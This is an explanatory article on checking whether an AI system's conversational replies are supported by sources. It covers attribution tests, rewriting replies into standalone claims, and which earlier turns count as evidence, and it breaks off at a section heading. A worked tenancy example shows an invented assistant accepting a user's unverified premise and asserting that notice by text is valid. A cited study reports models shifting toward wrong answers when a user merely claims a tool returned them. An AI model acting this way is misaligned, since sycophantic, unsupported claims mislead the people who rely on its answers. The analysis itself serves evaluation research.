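# Attributing claims to sources across long conversations and shifting context

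## What does it mean for a statement in a conversation to be supported by a source?

In research on AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language, attribution means showing that an identified source supports a statement. For example, a system attributes its answer when it tells someone the year the New York subway opened and points to an encyclopedia paragraph that gives that year. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) argue in *Attributed Question Answering* that attribution is useful because it lets a user or developer look at the source and decide how far to trust it.

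Checking an attribution is a matter of close reading when there is one sentence and one document, but it is harder in a conversation. By the fourth or fifth turn, a reply may be a sentence fragment that makes sense only when read with the question before it. Some of its content may come from an earlier answer or a passing remark by the user rather than from any document. It is also easy to confuse a supported statement with a true one or, in a conversation, with one that the participants have agreed on.

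### Support and truth

A reply is faithful if its permitted evidence supports everything it says. A statement is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. A statement can be supported or true without being both. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines unfaithfulness slightly more broadly, to include replies that violate the user's instructions or are logically inconsistent.

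In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and told the models to write them up as sentences. In some sets they replaced correct names and dates with wrong ones, for example dating the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 instead of 1620. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, despite being told to use only the input and keep every value exactly. That date was true but not supported by the input, whereas 2013 would have been supported but false.

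Corrections like this made little difference overall. Kochelka and colleagues scored faithfulness with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate how well the evidence supports a text. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores were only about 0.05 points lower for the altered inputs than for the true ones. The largest models averaged 4.92 on the altered inputs. This near-perfect score is right even though the text misdescribes the world, because the models' task was to repeat what they were given.

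Summarisation researchers had found some years earlier that a statement can be true without being supported by its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark unsupported passages in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Their example is an article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination for mayor of London, which never gives the year of the election. One machine summary correctly added "2016", as did the journalist's own summary. Maynez and colleagues call such an addition an extrinsic hallucination, meaning content that the document does not introduce. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material that the document does contain.

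"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" accepts true additions to a summary, because good summaries draw on background knowledge. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations it found (additions that the source document doesn't support) were wrong. That rate is for summarisers from 2020, and there is no reason to expect it of current models. Still, where additions are usually wrong, a missing source is a useful warning, even though it doesn't prove that a claim is false.

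Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria down formally. Take an answer, break it into claims $c$ (single statements that a checker can judge on their own), and compare them with a reference $R$. Write $R \models c$ when $R$ gives sufficient evidence for $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ when $R$ contradicts it. An answer fails on faithfulness if

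$$\exists c : R \not\models c$$

and it fails on factual correctness if

$$\exists c : R \models \neg c \;\lor\; (\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\,\text{true}(c)).$$

One unsupported claim makes an answer unfaithful. An answer is factually incorrect only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific claim (a name, a date, a number) that is untrue. The year "2016" in the summary is unfaithful because the article doesn't support it, but it counts as factually correct because it contradicts nothing in the article. The date 2013 for White Mountain is faithful but factually incorrect.

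The choice of criterion can change the results enormously. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, and then ran LLM judges on the same answers. Of the 300 answers written by the small model Mistral-7B, the main human annotator passed 147. GPT-5.4, with a prompt worded in terms of faithfulness to the reference answer, flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinated. With a prompt worded in terms of factual correctness it flagged 40. (Claude Opus 4.7 barely moved, from 28 to 24, so the effect depends on the judge as well as the wording.)

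Those 144 flags are errors only if the goal is to check whether the answers were correct. The reference answers in these datasets are short, and a judge that rejects every true detail missing from them is applying the definition of faithfulness as written.

### The "According to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed a test for support called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Bohnet and colleagues later adopted for question answering. AIS begins with the simplest case, a standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once given a time $t$.

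Their examples are about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison. "He was 25 years old" is not a standalone proposition, because nothing in it identifies "he". "George Harrison was 25 years old" is not one either, because it leaves out when. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out" is a standalone proposition.

The definition then has two conditions. The system must supply, along with the sentence $s$, a set of parts $P$ of some corpus $K$. ($K$ might be the whole of Wikipedia, and $P$ a single paragraph.) And the pair $(s, t)$ must be attributable to $P$, which holds if and only if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement

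> "According to $P$, $s$"

where the hearer interprets $s$ relative to the time $t$. Because of the requirement to supply $P$, a sentence with a perfectly good source somewhere in the corpus does not count if the system never points to it.

Suppose a paragraph $P$ gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, his first solo album, as November 1968. $P$ doesn't give his age, but a hearer can subtract the dates and agree that, according to $P$, he was 25 when the album came out. Support in this sense includes what a hearer can work out from the source.

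The time index handles sentences like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". The same paragraph gives his date of death as 29 November 2001. A hearer in December 2021 would affirm that, according to the paragraph, he died over 15 years ago. A hearer in 2010, given the same sentence and paragraph, would not.

Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the generic hearer is an idealisation, since real annotators differ in what they know. One of their examples is a passage that gives running times of 178 minutes for *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. These add up to 558 minutes, but to accept the passage as support for the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions.

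The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" allows for such cases but does not settle them. In their own studies, Rashkin and colleagues collected five judgments per example and told annotators to be strict. One example in the instructions is a reply that the New York subway opened in "late 1904", which fails because the document gives only the year.

The test deliberately does not assess whether a statement is true. Annotators were told to disregard whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and Rashkin and colleagues describe verification against a known source as necessary but not sufficient for good text. Bohnet and colleagues see leaving truth out as an advantage because factuality is difficult to judge for all but the simplest questions. The drawback is that an inaccurate source can still fully support a statement. If a source wrongly dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, any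 hearer should still affirm the statement "According to the input, the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013."

Many replies in a conversation can't be understood on their own. A system asked Harrison's age may answer only "he was 25 years old". In that case, AIS applies the test to an explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the reply's meaning in context but makes sense without the conversation.

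### Common ground, and where support can come from

People in a conversation also treat many things as settled without any source, and linguists and philosophers call these things common ground. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, counts a proposition as common ground when all the participants accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Acceptance here is broader than belief, since to accept something is to treat it as true for some reason. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines common ground less formally as everything that the members of a group think they know, believe, perceive or assume in common, whether through joint experience or through membership of the same community. A proposition can become common ground without anyone asserting it. In Stalnaker's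 example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know that she had a sister, but he doesn't question it, and from then on both of them take it for granted that she has one. A proposition can also become common ground without being true or having a source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) points out that two people can have it as common ground that Napoleon was Greek.

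A checker needs a defined evidence set, which is the material it accepts as support for a statement. In a conversation with an AI system, this set can include documents, tool results, the user's turns and the assistant's earlier turns.

Documents uncontroversially count as sources. Rashkin and colleagues counted only documents in the conversational part of their study. Annotators read the earlier turns to understand a reply, then looked for support in the document alone. When asked what other album the Verve had released besides *A Northern Soul*, one system repeated its own earlier sentence about *A Northern Soul*. All five annotators marked the reply as not attributable because the document they were given did not contain the information.

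The method in *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) checks each claim in an assistant turn against a reference text and a record of earlier assistant claims that have already passed the check. The record also includes opinions, so that the method can catch later turns that contradict them. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues compare the record to common ground but call it stricter, because a factual claim must be verified before it is added, even if the speakers believe it.

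A tool result is the output a system receives when it runs a search, queries a database or calls a calculator. *Tokengeist* (2026), a framework for tracing where the information in a reply came from, represents a conversation as a graph of linked events, including tool calls and their results. Its test conversations come from systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and the longer chains of events in them almost always pass through a tool call. Chains in ordinary dialogue without tools may look different.

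User turns are hard to treat as sources. A user is often the only source about their own life, such as when they sent a message or what somebody promised them, but they can also be mistaken. A user assertion is something that the user states or takes for granted and that no document in the evidence set confirms. The rules for checking a reply determine whether user assertions and earlier assistant turns count as evidence, so the same reply can pass under one set of rules and fail under another.

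### A worked example

The following conversation is invented. A tenant is consulting an assistant that has a single document, an extract from the tenancy agreement:

> "Notice is 28 days, by signed letter. The deposit is returned within 10 days of the tenancy's end."

The tenant asks how much notice to give, and the assistant says 28 days, by signed letter. The tenant then writes, "my landlord agreed to take it by text, so when do I get the deposit back?" The assistant replies that a text is valid since the landlord agreed, and that the deposit comes back within 10 days of the tenancy ending. The tenant asks, "I texted on 3 May, when does it end?" The assistant answers that it ends on 31 May, so the tenant should have the deposit back by 10 June.

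The assistant's three replies contain seven claims:

1. Notice is 28 days.
2. Notice must be by signed letter.
3. The landlord agreed to accept notice by text.
4. Notice by text is therefore valid.
5. The deposit comes back within 10 days of the tenancy's end.
6. The tenancy ends on 31 May.
7. The deposit is due by 10 June.

Claims 1, 2 and 5 restate the document almost word for word, so a checker should have little trouble with them. The other four are hard to judge.

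The tenant is the only source for claim 3. Like Alice's sister, it came up as background to a question about something else, and the assistant accepted it without comment and repeated it as fact. The document contains nothing about such an agreement.

Claim 4 is harder still, because the document requires a signed letter and does not mention whether the landlord can waive that requirement. To conclude from the landlord's agreement that the notice is valid, a reader needs a premise about what landlords may waive, and nobody in the conversation has supplied one. The claim is also in tension with claim 2, which the assistant made in its previous answer and never withdrew. Whether claim 4 is true is a separate question that depends on the law where the tenant lives.

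The arithmetic in claim 6 is right, since 28 days after 3 May is 31 May. (The assistant did the calculation itself. If it had called a date calculator, the output would be a tool result, and the example would have all four kinds of possible evidence.) The 28 days come from the document and the date comes from the tenant, so the claim needs both sources. The calculation assumes that the period runs from the day the tenant sent the text, which the document does not specify. It also assumes that the text counted as notice, which is claim 4. Because "3 May" doesn't include a year, the claim also needs the time index that Rashkin and colleagues built into their test.

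Claim 7 adds the 10 days from claim 5 to the date in claim 6. The sum is again correct, but the result depends on everything that claim 6 depends on. If the text was not valid notice, 10 June is the wrong date.

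## How is a reply turned into a claim that can be checked?

The "According to" test needs a complete statement, and replies in a conversation are often incomplete. In the George Harrison dialogue, the user has just learned that Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. The user then asks, "how old was he when it was released?", and the system replies, "25 years old". Before anyone can check this reply against a document, they have to work out that it means Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released.

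### The full definition of AIS

To cover such replies, Rashkin and colleagues extend AIS from standalone propositions to any sentence in a conversation, counting questions and fragments as sentences. The context $c$ of a sentence $s$ is a pair $(c_l, t)$. The linguistic context $c_l$ is everything the user and the system said before $s$, in order and labelled by speaker, and $t$ is the time.

An explicature of $s$, written $E(c, s)$, is a paraphrase that a reader can interpret knowing only $t$, without the earlier conversation. It must also have the same truth-conditional meaning as $s$ has in context, which means that the two are true in exactly the same circumstances. Several wordings usually qualify, and the definition treats them as interchangeable.

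For the reply "25 years old", a suitable explicature is "When *Wonderwall Music* came out, George Harrison was 25". Only the age comes from the reply, and the rest comes from the earlier turns.

Some replies have no explicature. If the system had answered "the band was The Beatles", a reader wouldn't know which band it meant, because nobody had mentioned one. "It was 25" is also unclear, since "it" is the wrong pronoun for a person and 25 might not be an age. Rashkin and colleagues call such replies uninterpretable and write $E(c, s) = \text{NULL}$.

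A sentence $s$ in context $c$ is then attributable to identified sources if and only if four conditions hold:

1. The system supplies, along with $s$, a set of parts $P$ of some corpus $K$.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in its context, so its explicature is not NULL.
3. That explicature is a standalone proposition.
4. The explicature passes the "According to $P$" test at time $t$.

Condition 3 rules out questions. Suppose the system adds, "Have you heard that album?" Its explicature is clear ("Have you heard the album *Wonderwall Music*?"), but "According to $P$, have you heard the album" makes no sense. Rashkin and colleagues leave questions to future work and suggest that a checker might test their presuppositions, the things a question takes for granted. This is a gap because questions can carry false information. If an assistant asks a tenant, "Has the landlord returned the deposit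 you paid in March?", the question presupposes a payment in March, which AIS does not test.

### Judging the meaning before seeing the source

Rashkin and colleagues' annotators answered two questions, without having to write explicatures or learn the formal definition. They first saw the conversation and the reply, but not the source, and said whether they could interpret all the information in the reply. If they could, they then saw the source and said whether it fully supported the reply. Otherwise, the task ended.

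Annotators don't see the source at first because people fill gaps in what they read by guessing what the speaker meant, and a source makes guessing easier. An annotator who is already looking at Harrison's dates might use them to interpret "it was 25" as his age, then use the same dates to confirm that reading. Rashkin and colleagues report that, in their experience running the study, hiding the source was crucial for keeping annotators strict about interpretability.

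Under the written instructions, annotators must still ignore the source in the second stage when they work out what a reply says. If a user asks which network *Days of Our Lives* is on, the reply "NBC" counts as the full statement that the show is on NBC. If a user asks how many championships Michael Jordan won, the reply "it is the best team in the NBA" counts as unclear, whatever the source contains.

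Keeping the two judgments separate also shows where a system fails. Rashkin and colleagues tested a small version of Google's T5 model on 200 conversational questions, giving it the right document each time. Without training on such conversations, 43% of its replies were interpretable, and after training, 99% were. Among the interpretable replies, the share that the document supported rose only from 82.6% to 87.9%. Although T5 is an old model, the result still shows that looking only at the support figures can hide most of an improvement.

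### Rewriting sentences and questions

Decontextualisation is the task of writing such a paraphrase. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) counts a rewritten sentence as valid if a reader can interpret it with no preceding text and it keeps the original's truth-conditional meaning. Annotators rewrote sentences from Wikipedia. Typical edits replaced "she" with a name, deleted a "therefore" that pointed back to an earlier sentence, or added a phrase such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". In the training data, 60% of sentences needed an edit and 31% could already stand alone. Annotators judged the other 9% infeasible to rewrite this way, often because the sentence was part of a story or depended heavily on the few sentences before it.

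When two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the rewritten sentences, they rated only 78.5% of the human versions as sufficiently and correctly decontextualised. A pilot study found news and literary text substantially harder to decontextualise than Wikipedia text.

The definition also deliberately doesn't require a rewrite to preserve what a speaker only implies. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, Susan asks whether Croatia's football team has ever won the World Cup, and Jon says, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". A valid rewrite replaces "their" with the team's name and adds the competition, but it can omit the "no" that Jon implies. A checker that works from the rewrite may therefore never test the answer Susan took from Jon's reply.

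Question rewriting does the same for the user's turns, usually so that a search engine can use them. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a sequence of questions about Uranus and Neptune from TREC CAsT, a set of test conversations for search systems. The fourth question is "Why is it tilted?", which a rewriter would turn into "Why is Uranus tilted?" The tenth, asked nine turns after the user last named Uranus, is "How are these two planets similar to each other?" The CANARD dataset pairs conversational questions with rewrites like these. QReCC, which supplied the conversations for Rashkin and colleagues' T5 test, combines question rewriting with finding passages and answering questions.

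A rewrite that helps a search can still harm the verdict, because a fact-checking system often uses the same text as its search query and as the claim it judges. Two studies show this on DialFact, a dataset of conversational claims to check against Wikipedia. In *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023) automatically replaced pronouns and other references with what they referred to. The search then found 67.0% of the relevant documents, up from 56.85%. But when the checker received the correct evidence directly, the rewriting barely changed its accuracy (58.73% before, 58.60% after).

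Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, found pronouns in 42.1% of DialFact's claims. Replacing them improved the search but lowered the whole pipeline's macro-F1 score from 22.60 to 20.73 out of 100. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three possible verdicts. The scores are low partly because the checker read only one retrieved passage per claim. Park and Zubiaga attribute the drop to rewrites that changed the original meaning, for example by replacing a pronoun with the wrong name.

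Their remedy is to score each rewrite and fall back on the original wording if the score is too low:

$$g = 0.4\,e + 0.2\,m + 0.4\,(1 - d)$$

A language model compares the rewrite with the original in context and estimates the probability that each entails the other (guarantees its truth) or contradicts it. The lower entailment probability is $e$, the higher contradiction probability is $d$, and $m$ measures how similar the two wordings are. The system keeps a rewrite if its score $g$ is at least 0.70, which happened for just under half of the test claims. With this filter, the pipeline scored 23.22, slightly better than without rewriting.

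### Splitting a reply into claims

Most replies make more than one claim, and a checker that judges a reply as a whole can miss an error. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example from a dataset of scientific claims, a sentence saying that a gene variant increases two processes in neurons and causes the neurons to degenerate. The evidence supports both increases but contradicts the claim that the variant causes degeneration. The checker marked the whole sentence as supported, but caught the error when the sentence was split into three claims.

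In a conversation, the splitter needs the earlier turns as well. VISTA, the method from Lewis and colleagues, gives a language model the assistant's whole turn and the dialogue so far, and asks for a numbered list of claims in which pronouns and similar references are replaced by what they refer to. Lewis and colleagues don't split the turn into sentences first, because in their experiments doing so lost claims that were only implied or that referred back to something else.

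They also instruct the model to list presuppositions as separate claims. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields two:

- Embroidery is a needlework technique.
- The assistant didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique.

An encyclopedia can support the first claim but doesn't cover the second. Judged as one unit, the sentence would fail the "According to" test, even though its only claim about embroidery is well supported.

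Deciding when to stop splitting a reply into claims is hard. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides naturally into one claim per state but could also yield "California exists". Joko and colleagues ran two published extraction methods on the same 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations, using the same language model and supplying the conversation history to both. One method extracted 31,108 claims and the other 90,797. The percentage of supported claims in a set of replies therefore means little unless the extraction method is known.

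Claims that a language model extracts from a long answer usually match the answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 long answers. One claim did not match its answer, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text.

Even if every piece of a reply is accurate, the whole may not be. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries because two parts can each match the article but misrepresent it together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covers that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each piece came with its own matching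 evidence and reliable labels, but with coarse evidence and noisy labels it could make no difference or make results worse.

### How much context a claim should carry

Each claim has to include enough context to keep its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles, on which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but a fact-checker might find him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false, even though that opposition doesn't conflict with the original sentence.

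Missing context can also make a false claim look true. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a machine-written biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim is only that "Ann Jansson" won the medal, evidence about another athlete with the same name will seem to support it.

Adding everything known about Jansson would prevent the mix-up, but it creates another problem. A claim that also gave her date of birth and her club would need a source that confirms both. Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two criteria. A rewritten claim must identify its people and events uniquely, and among the rewrites $\mathcal{M}$ that do so, the best is the one that the most documents support:

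$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

where $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support $m$. "The Swedish footballer" will usually beat a date of birth, because more documents mention it.

To measure the harm from excess detail, Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported a claim's main fact but left out one of the added details. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of all claims went from supported to unsupported. After checking these cases by hand, they blamed unnecessary detail for 72.5% of them, or roughly 10% of all claims. With a more restrictive prompt, 3.9% of all claims became unsupported, and the same check blamed unnecessary detail for 43.8% of those, or roughly 2% of all claims.

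Adding context to claims can also raise their scores. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) split biographies written by 12 language models into short claims, such as "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s", and found that 33% were supported. When they added names and other context to the same claims, 46% were supported. They point out that a longer claim makes it unclear which part the checker should judge, so their method gives the checker the short claim to judge and the long one to explain it.

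Metropolitansky and Larson propose judging whether missing context matters by whether it changes the verdict. They write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for each version separately, and compare the verdicts. These differed for between 11% and 14% of claims across four extraction methods and two search engines. Their own extractor, Claimify, had the fewest problems, but by only one to two percentage points. When readers would be unlikely to agree on what a sentence means, Claimify labels it "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing, much as AIS assigns NULL. It can also put inferred context in square brackets to show readers which parts are interpretation, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

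*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context but scores it separately. It represents "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" as a core fact (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores two out of three instead of zero. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of two earlier methods.

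Partial credit makes sense for grading biographies, but it is risky for advice. If the assistant in the tenancy example had said that the deposit comes back within 10 days of *giving notice*, it would get half marks for getting the 10 days right, but the tenant would expect the money by 13 May, four weeks too early.

### The last turn of the tenancy conversation

The assistant's last turn in that example was "it ends on 31 May, so you should have the deposit back by 10 June". It gives two explicatures:

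- The tenancy ends on 31 May.
- The tenant should have the deposit back by 10 June.

A system that stores claims for later use would also have to add the year. The split drops the word "so", which the assistant used to present the second date as a consequence of the first. VISTA's instructions might produce a third claim, that the tenant paid a deposit, because nobody can get "the deposit back" otherwise. Claim 3 in the original list, the landlord's agreement, arose in the same way.

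A more decontextualised version of the first explicature might read "The tenancy, which the tenant ended by a text that the landlord had agreed to accept, ends on 31 May". Suppose the landlord later sends a letter that confirms the 31 May end date but doesn't mention the text. The letter supports the short version of the claim, but not the long one.

The pronoun "it" is the easiest word to get wrong. A lenient checker that accepts the document and the tenant's statements as evidence, and treats the text as valid notice, passes the claim that the tenancy ends on 31 May. But the assistant's previous reply also mentioned a period of 10 days, and a careless rewriter might think "it" refers to that period. The claim then becomes "The 10 days for returning the deposit end on 31 May". On the same evidence, those days end on 10 June, so the checker marks the claim as contradicted. It would also find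 that the assistant had contradicted itself within one sentence, although only the rewriter made a mistake.

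## Which earlier turns may count as evidence?

Once a checker has a list of claims, it needs a rule for what it may compare them with. In the tenancy conversation, two earlier turns supply information missing from the document. The tenant says the landlord agreed to accept notice by text, and the assistant replies that the text is therefore valid. Six of the seven claims pass if the checker accepts both turns as evidence, but only three pass if it accepts neither.

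### What a user's message is evidence of

If a tenant writes that the landlord agreed, that message proves the claim "You said the landlord agreed", because anyone can scroll up and read it. For the separate claim "the landlord agreed", the message is only a report, which could be mistaken.

Stalnaker calls a remark in a conversation a manifest event, meaning that when it happens, everyone present recognises that it has. Even a listener who changes no opinion about the subject comes to believe that the speaker said something. A transcript is therefore conclusive evidence of what people said in it. Its strength as evidence of anything else depends on who was speaking and about what.

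Whoever sets up the check has to decide whether the tenant counts as a source, because the tenant's message would pass the "According to" test as easily as a letter from the landlord would.

Language models confuse the two kinds of claim in both directions. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that models struggled to confirm that a user held a belief when the belief was false. Accuracy was 80.7% on tasks about a third person's beliefs but only 54.4% on first-person ones. A later version of the study put 13,000 questions to 24 models. The newest models could tell true statements from false ones more than 90% of the time but still had trouble with sentences that began "I believe that", according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify...* An LLM judge with this weakness might reject "you said the landlord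 agreed" because nothing confirms the agreement, even though the transcript shows that the user said it.

The opposite mistake is to treat a report of a source as the source itself. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The claim was particularly persuasive when it was presented as the output of a lookup tool. But most models shifted toward the wrong answer nearly as much when the user merely said that the tool had returned it.

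### What users can vouch for

Users can generally vouch for their own plans, preferences and circumstances. If the tenant writes "I want to be out before June", a checker doesn't need a document to confirm it. On public facts, law and medicine, a user's word carries no special weight. A tenant who says that the legal minimum notice is 14 days may be right, but the claim needs to be checked against the law.

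Many remarks mix the two. *PLawBench* (2026), a set of legal consultation tasks for language models, includes clients who say that someone "defrauded" them when the facts don't meet the legal definition of fraud. Such a client may describe the events accurately but be wrong that they were fraud. *PLawBench* notes that a good adviser has to ask follow-up questions to recover the facts that matter.

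"My landlord agreed to take it by text" is a remark of this kind. The tenant presumably knows what the landlord said, but the landlord may have said "sure, just text me when you know your dates", which could be consent to notice by text or a request for early warning before the letter arrives. A careful assistant would ask for the landlord's words, and a careful checker would take the tenant's word that the two talked and the landlord seemed to agree, but not that the agreement changed the terms of the contract.

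### Four rules and their scores

Here are four possible rules for the evidence set:

- **Documents only.** The tenancy agreement is the only evidence.
- **Documents and user.** The checker also accepts user assertions, but only on matters that the user can vouch for.
- **All earlier turns.** It also accepts everything the assistant said in previous replies.
- **Verified claims.** It accepts the assistant's earlier claims only if they passed the check when the assistant made them.

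Applied to the seven claims, they give these results:

| Claim | Documents only | Documents and user | All earlier turns | Verified claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice is 28 days | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. Notice must be by signed letter | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 3. The landlord agreed to a text | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 4. Notice by text is therefore valid | fail | fail | fail | fail |
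| 5. Deposit comes back within 10 days | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 6. The tenancy ends on 31 May | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 7. The deposit is due by 10 June | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| **Passed** | **3 of 7** | **4 of 7** | **6 of 7** | **4 of 7** |

The tenant's word, if accepted, is evidence of the landlord's agreement and the date of the text. But the end date still depends on the assumption that the text counted as notice, and neither the document nor anything the tenant can vouch for supports that assumption.

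Under the all-earlier-turns rule, the assistant's own reply supplies that assumption. The checker flags "Notice by text is valid" when the assistant first says it, because no earlier turn supports it. One turn later, the claim counts as evidence, and both dates follow by arithmetic. The checker therefore passes the dates the tenant will act on, even though they depend on a claim it flagged. If the assistant had repeated in its last reply that the text was valid, the checker would have passed that too.

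This makes the score misleading. The same conversation scores 57% under one rule and 86% under another, and the higher score comes from the weaker evidence.

It helps to write the two rules for earlier answers side by side. Let $D$ be the documents, $U_t$ the admissible user assertions up to the message that the assistant is answering at turn $t$, and $A_i$ the claims in the assistant's $i$-th reply. Accepting all earlier turns gives the evidence set

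$$E_t = D \cup U_t \cup A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_{t-1}.$$

Accepting only verified claims gives

$$E_t = D \cup U_t \cup V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_{t-1}, \qquad V_i = \{c \in A_i : E_i \models c\}.$$

Under the second definition, the first reply can draw only on the documents and the user. Each later reply can also draw on earlier claims that were already supported. Everything in the set therefore traces back to a document or the user. As long as support carries over from one step to the next and the checker makes no mistakes, the stored claims never change a verdict, so this rule gives the same 4 of 7 as using only the documents and the user.

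The store is still useful when the documents change between turns, as they do in VISTA, a similar method from Lewis and colleagues. Suppose the system had fetched the tenancy agreement only for the first question, and a general page about deposits for the other two. By the last reply, a checker without a store would have no evidence for the 28 days.

The weak point is that the checker must make no mistakes. A lenient checker might accept a landlord's agreement as enough to call the text valid. That claim would then enter the store as verified, both dates would follow, and the conversation would score 7 of 7.

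### What a ban on earlier answers would cost

Earlier replies sometimes cause errors in real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 729 GPT-5.2 replies from 150 real conversations for errors caused by an earlier reply. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), including 27 in which GPT-5.2 repeated a false claim from an earlier reply or treated it as true. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the answers again. All flagged errors of the three most common types disappeared, including the 27 repeated or assumed false claims, so the content of the earlier replies caused these errors, not just the length of the conversation.

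These experiments concern what a model reads when it writes, not what a checker accepts as support, but they give some idea of how much depends on earlier answers. Hiding all the assistant's earlier replies made quality only modestly worse, and replacing each with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text. About 36% of the users' later messages were self-contained. Others were not, such as one from a user who had asked for citations and then wrote, "The second one is not working," which can't be answered without seeing the list.

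A checker that never looked at the assistant's earlier answers would have similar trouble. It couldn't confirm "I told you earlier that notice must be by signed letter", because the earlier reply is the only evidence for that claim. It would also find no support for a correction such as "I was wrong to say that the text was valid". And if the assistant said "notice must be by signed letter" in one reply and "notice by text is valid" in another, the checker would miss the inconsistency unless it read both.

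A checker can read the assistant's earlier answers to work out what a reply means and whether it contradicts them, without counting those answers as support for what they assert. As with the tenant's message, the assistant's earlier reply proves that the assistant said the text was valid but is no evidence that it was.

### How a question can add a premise

In the tenancy conversation, the tenant asks, "I texted on 3 May, when does it end?" The tenant is assuming that the tenancy will end and, in this context, that the text will end it, but nobody argues that the text started the notice period. A checker that accepted this assumption as a user assertion would pass both dates without examining the step between them. The documents-and-user rule therefore has to exclude things the user can't vouch for.

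Accepting a presupposition like this without comment is called accommodation. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) described it as a rule in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. If someone says something at time $t$ that is acceptable only if $P$ is already presupposed, and it wasn't, then $P$ becomes presupposed at $t$, other things being equal and within certain limits. Lewis adds that nobody must object. If someone says that the king of France is bald and a listener replies "But France has three kings!", the presupposition isn't established.

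David Lewis compares conversation with baseball, where four balls entitle the batter to walk to first base. A batter who walks after only three has broken the rules, and his walking doesn't turn three balls into four. In conversation, however, the shared assumptions very often shift to make whatever someone has just said acceptable. A faithfulness check ought to work like baseball. The tenant may talk as if the text were valid, and the assistant may go along with it, but neither changes the evidence.

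Questions are an effective way to add a premise because they ask about something else. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of Peter, who asks Mary, "How old is the king of France?" If Mary says "65", Peter will conclude that she also thinks France has a king, though she hasn't asserted it. To avoid this, she has to tell Peter he is wrong instead of answering, which is awkward. Answering yes or no to "Did the voters find out that the party wants to leave the euro?" likewise takes the party's position for granted.

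### Two experiments on political questions

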